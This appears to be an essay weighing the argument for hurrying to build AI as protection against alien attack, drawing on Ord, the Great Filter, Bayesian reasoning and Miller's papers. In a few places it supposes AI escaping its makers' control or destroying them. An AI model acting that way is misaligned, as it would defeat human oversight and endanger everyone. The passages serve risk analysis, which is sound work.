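| Average wait for an attack | Largest increase in AI risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 million years | 1 in 50 million |

If hurrying raised the risk from our own AI from 10% to 11%, the average wait for an alien attack would have to be less than 1,000 years to justify hurrying. A constant threat of that size is very hard to believe given humanity's history. The philosopher Toby Ord uses our survival to estimate natural risks in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries, and the chance of surviving that long with a 1% risk per century is about 1 in 540 million. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance would be about 10⁻⁸⁷.

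This evidence does not rule out an attacker that ignored us until we used radio, since we have survived with radio for only about a century. The strongest argument for building AI quickly therefore involves a nearby civilization that has only recently noticed us. But that civilization would probably be much older than ours. If it were 100 million years ahead, getting AI 20 years sooner would close only one five-millionth of the gap.

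AI might still help us survive without matching the attacker's technology, for example by helping people settle so many places that no attack could reach them all. But this would justify hurrying only if the attack came after the work had made a difference and before a more careful programme could have done the same. Neither of Naudé's arguments gives a reason to think an attack is likely in those decades.

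### Ord's ranking of the alien risk

Naudé complains that Ord considers and dismisses the risk from alien AI in a single paragraph of *The Precipice* (2020), his book surveying existential risks. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, Ord includes aliens in "other anthropogenic risks", along with dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. He gives the whole group about a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

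Ord puts the risk from AI built by humans at about 1 in 10. Even if aliens accounted for the entire 1 in 50, that would be only a fifth of the risk he assigns to AI. His actual figure for aliens must be much lower, since he dismisses that risk and the 1 in 50 also covers several others.

*The Precipice* makes ten recommendations about natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Ord puts at only 1 in 10,000 altogether, but none specifically about the group of risks that includes aliens. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* finds this odd, but suggests that Ord may have been less sure what anyone could do about those risks. That is a good reason in the case of aliens, because nobody knows what would stop an unknown superintelligence, whereas astronomers can look for asteroids and engineers can plan to deflect them.

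A single paragraph does little to show that the risk is small, but Naudé does not estimate its probability either. Neglect alone does not make a risk a priority, because extra work must also be likely to reduce it. The risk has not been entirely neglected, since Turchin's *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* surveys many possible alien dangers. Turchin expects civilizations to be so rare that a typical galaxy may have less than one, which would put most of these dangers very far away.

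### A humanity that never built superintelligence

Some people who fear AI much more than Naudé does agree that we will need it eventually. They guess that if humanity somehow never built superintelligence, there would be an 80% chance that aliens or an alien AI would eventually overrun it. Of that, 50% is for an evolved species and 30% is for an AI that had escaped its makers' control. They say these are rough guesses that more thought might change.

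If all that mattered was who ended up controlling our part of the universe, these odds would seem to justify building an AI with a 75% chance of destroying us. That would still leave a 25% chance of success, compared with 20% if we never built one. But the guess comes with another, that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, so humanity without superintelligence might last 100 million years before meeting them. If 8 billion people were alive at any time and each lived 80 years, that would be 10¹⁶ lives. Building the AI would put all of them at risk this century. Naudé's footnote has the same problem, because it treats extinction in the distant future as no better than extinction now.

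The people who made the 4 to 1 estimate don't want humanity to rush to build superintelligence. They see no plausible future in which humanity never builds it, so they think the choice is how carefully to build it. They expect that a superintelligence built before people understand how to shape its goals would kill everyone and fill our part of the universe with something worthless.

They would even rather lose the future to aliens than to an AI with badly chosen goals. An alien species would have evolved, as we did, so it might care about at least some things we would recognize as valuable. They think such an AI is much less likely to do so. This comparison is very uncertain, because humans are the only technological species anyone has studied. They also acknowledge that an alien that shared more of our concerns might be better at cruelty.

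They also don't expect a war if humanity does build an aligned superintelligence. By the time we met another spacefaring civilization, both sides should have reached the limits of technology, and each would gain more by trading than by fighting a long war. If they are right, we need to reach those limits before we meet anyone, but we gain no protection by reaching them a century earlier. If there are no such limits, an older civilization might stay ahead of us however fast we advanced.

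### How the silence should affect risk policy

*The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017) argues, in a passage that Naudé quotes, that even peaceful aliens have a reason to expand. A species that was happy at home would know that evolution might produce a conquering or murderous species somewhere else. If the peaceful species left the surrounding stars empty, such a rival might take them and eventually overpower it. Settling those stars first "might be a prudent means of self-defense".

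This makes it harder to attribute cosmic silence to everyone else being peaceful. It also gives humanity a reason to expand, whether or not we approve of conquest. But the same fear could make a civilization stay small, as in Lane's account. The argument is stronger for a civilization that expects its rivals to expand openly than for one that expects them to hide and strike.

The economist Miller discussed the policy implications in a lecture. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) is an attendee's account of it, which Miller checked. He thinks humanity is in a dangerous period because we can already destroy ourselves but cannot yet settle the Galaxy. He compares us to a person about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone else who tried has died. Over the next few centuries, though, he thinks aliens are less likely to cause our extinction than bioterrorism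 or a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

Hanson thought that some explanations of why we see no alien civilizations should make humanity much more wary of disasters, but we also have to ask how much good that wariness would do. If almost every civilization fails at our stage, obvious precautions can't be enough, because many of the others would have taken them too. We would have good reason to be afraid, but we would need to know why the others failed before choosing different precautions.

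If a filter ahead of us lets through one civilization in a million, a huge effort that doubled our chance of survival would raise it to only two in a million. If the filter is behind us and we face an ordinary 20% risk of extinction, halving that risk would raise our chance of survival from 80% to 90%. A filter ahead of us would put us in greater danger, but most of the practical benefit of being careful comes from the possibility that there isn't one. The exception would be a filter with a simple remedy that almost everyone else had missed.

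The silence may not be a strong reason to expect such a filter if Sandberg and colleagues are right that it mainly suggests life or intelligence is rare.

### When two warnings are better than one

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that the more confident we are in a late filter, the less confident we should be that AI is a major danger, and vice versa. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) argues that if we find evidence for both dangers but know that at most one can be real, we should possibly be more optimistic than if we had evidence for only one.

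For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a late filter threatens us, a 10% chance that AI does, and an 80% chance that neither does. Our methods of assessing these dangers have a 90% chance of being perfectly reliable. If they are not reliable, they are useless, and have a 50% chance of raising an alarm about each danger whether or not it is real.

If only the alarm for a late filter goes off, there is about an 83% chance that we face one of the two dangers. If both alarms go off, our methods for assessing the dangers must be useless, because the two dangers can't both be real, and we should return to the 20% chance we started with. This reasoning fails if the methods are independent, since the failure of one would not make us distrust the other. We also can't completely rule out that both dangers are real, because an AI might destroy its makers and then break down or stay at home.

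### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is lifeless

Evidence from other planets could also change our priorities. Bostrom hopes that space probes find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars, because discovering life that began there independently would make it more likely that a filter lies ahead of us. The size of that increase depends on our prior beliefs.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Great Filter is the origin of life, a 40% chance that it is a later step in our past, and a 10% chance that it is still ahead of us. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would rule out the first possibility, leaving odds of 40 to 10 between the other two and doubling the chance of a filter ahead to 20%. If fossils of complex animals also eliminated nine-tenths of the probability assigned to later steps in our past, the odds would become 4 to 10, and the chance of a filter ahead would rise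 to 71%.

Verendel and Häggström (2017), in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, examine the argument using Bayes' rule and find that whether it succeeds depends critically on the starting probabilities. For example, with initial chances of 50%, 49% and 1%, where the 1% is for a filter ahead, finding the microbes would raise that chance to only 2%.

A lifeless Mars would be only mildly reassuring. We would expect to find no life there if life rarely begins, but Mars might also be lifeless because it is cold and dry. Bostrom adds that humanity could be alone and still be in danger, because we may have passed one improbable step and still face another.

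Rutt, in *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*, calls the survival of other civilizations the most hopeful possibility for existential risk policy, because it would show that some civilizations survive such risks. Finding microbes would not show this. But a surviving civilization might also be a threat, so finding one could ease our fear of destroying ourselves while increasing our fear of other civilizations.

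This is the best argument for Naudé's third recommendation. Studying Mars, searching for signs of life around other stars and testing theories of how life began could all change how likely a late filter seems. Unlike hurrying to build AI, this research would add little risk of extinction.

### What a distant threat can justify

Someone who cared only about surviving an encounter with aliens would still have to start with nearer dangers. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have about a 1% chance of lasting 25 centuries. Humanity would need to reduce the average risk to about 1 in 3 million per century to have an even chance of lasting 200 million years, which is near the low end of Hanson and colleagues' estimates of the time until we meet a grabby civilization.

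People might still want to hurry for the sake of the lives that an expanding humanity could support. Naudé cites an estimate from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. But Bostrom argues in the same article that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so by his reckoning a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

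*Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson's discussion of Hanson's model, suggests by its title that we might also have little warning of an expanding civilization. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilization that set out from a billion light years away at 99.9999% of the speed of light would arrive only about 1,000 years after the light from its departure. This is a reason to prepare before we see anyone coming, but even 1,000 years is much longer than the few decades we might save by hurrying. An attack from a nearby star could come with only months of warning, but that would not be a distant threat.

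A threat millions of years away can justify avoiding choices that our descendants could never reverse. For example, Miller suggested in his lecture that we broadcast as loudly as possible for a month and watch for strange activity. By the end of the month, we could see a response only from something within about 15 light days, hardly beyond the solar system. The signal would keep travelling for millions of years, and the attendee who described the lecture worried it might endanger our distant descendants.

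A permanent ban on superintelligence could be another such choice. If the 4 to 1 estimate is anywhere near right, a ban that nobody could ever lift might eventually leave humanity defenceless. A temporary ban would not have this problem, since even waiting 1,000 years to learn how to build AI safely would take only 0.0005% of the time before a meeting 200 million years from now.
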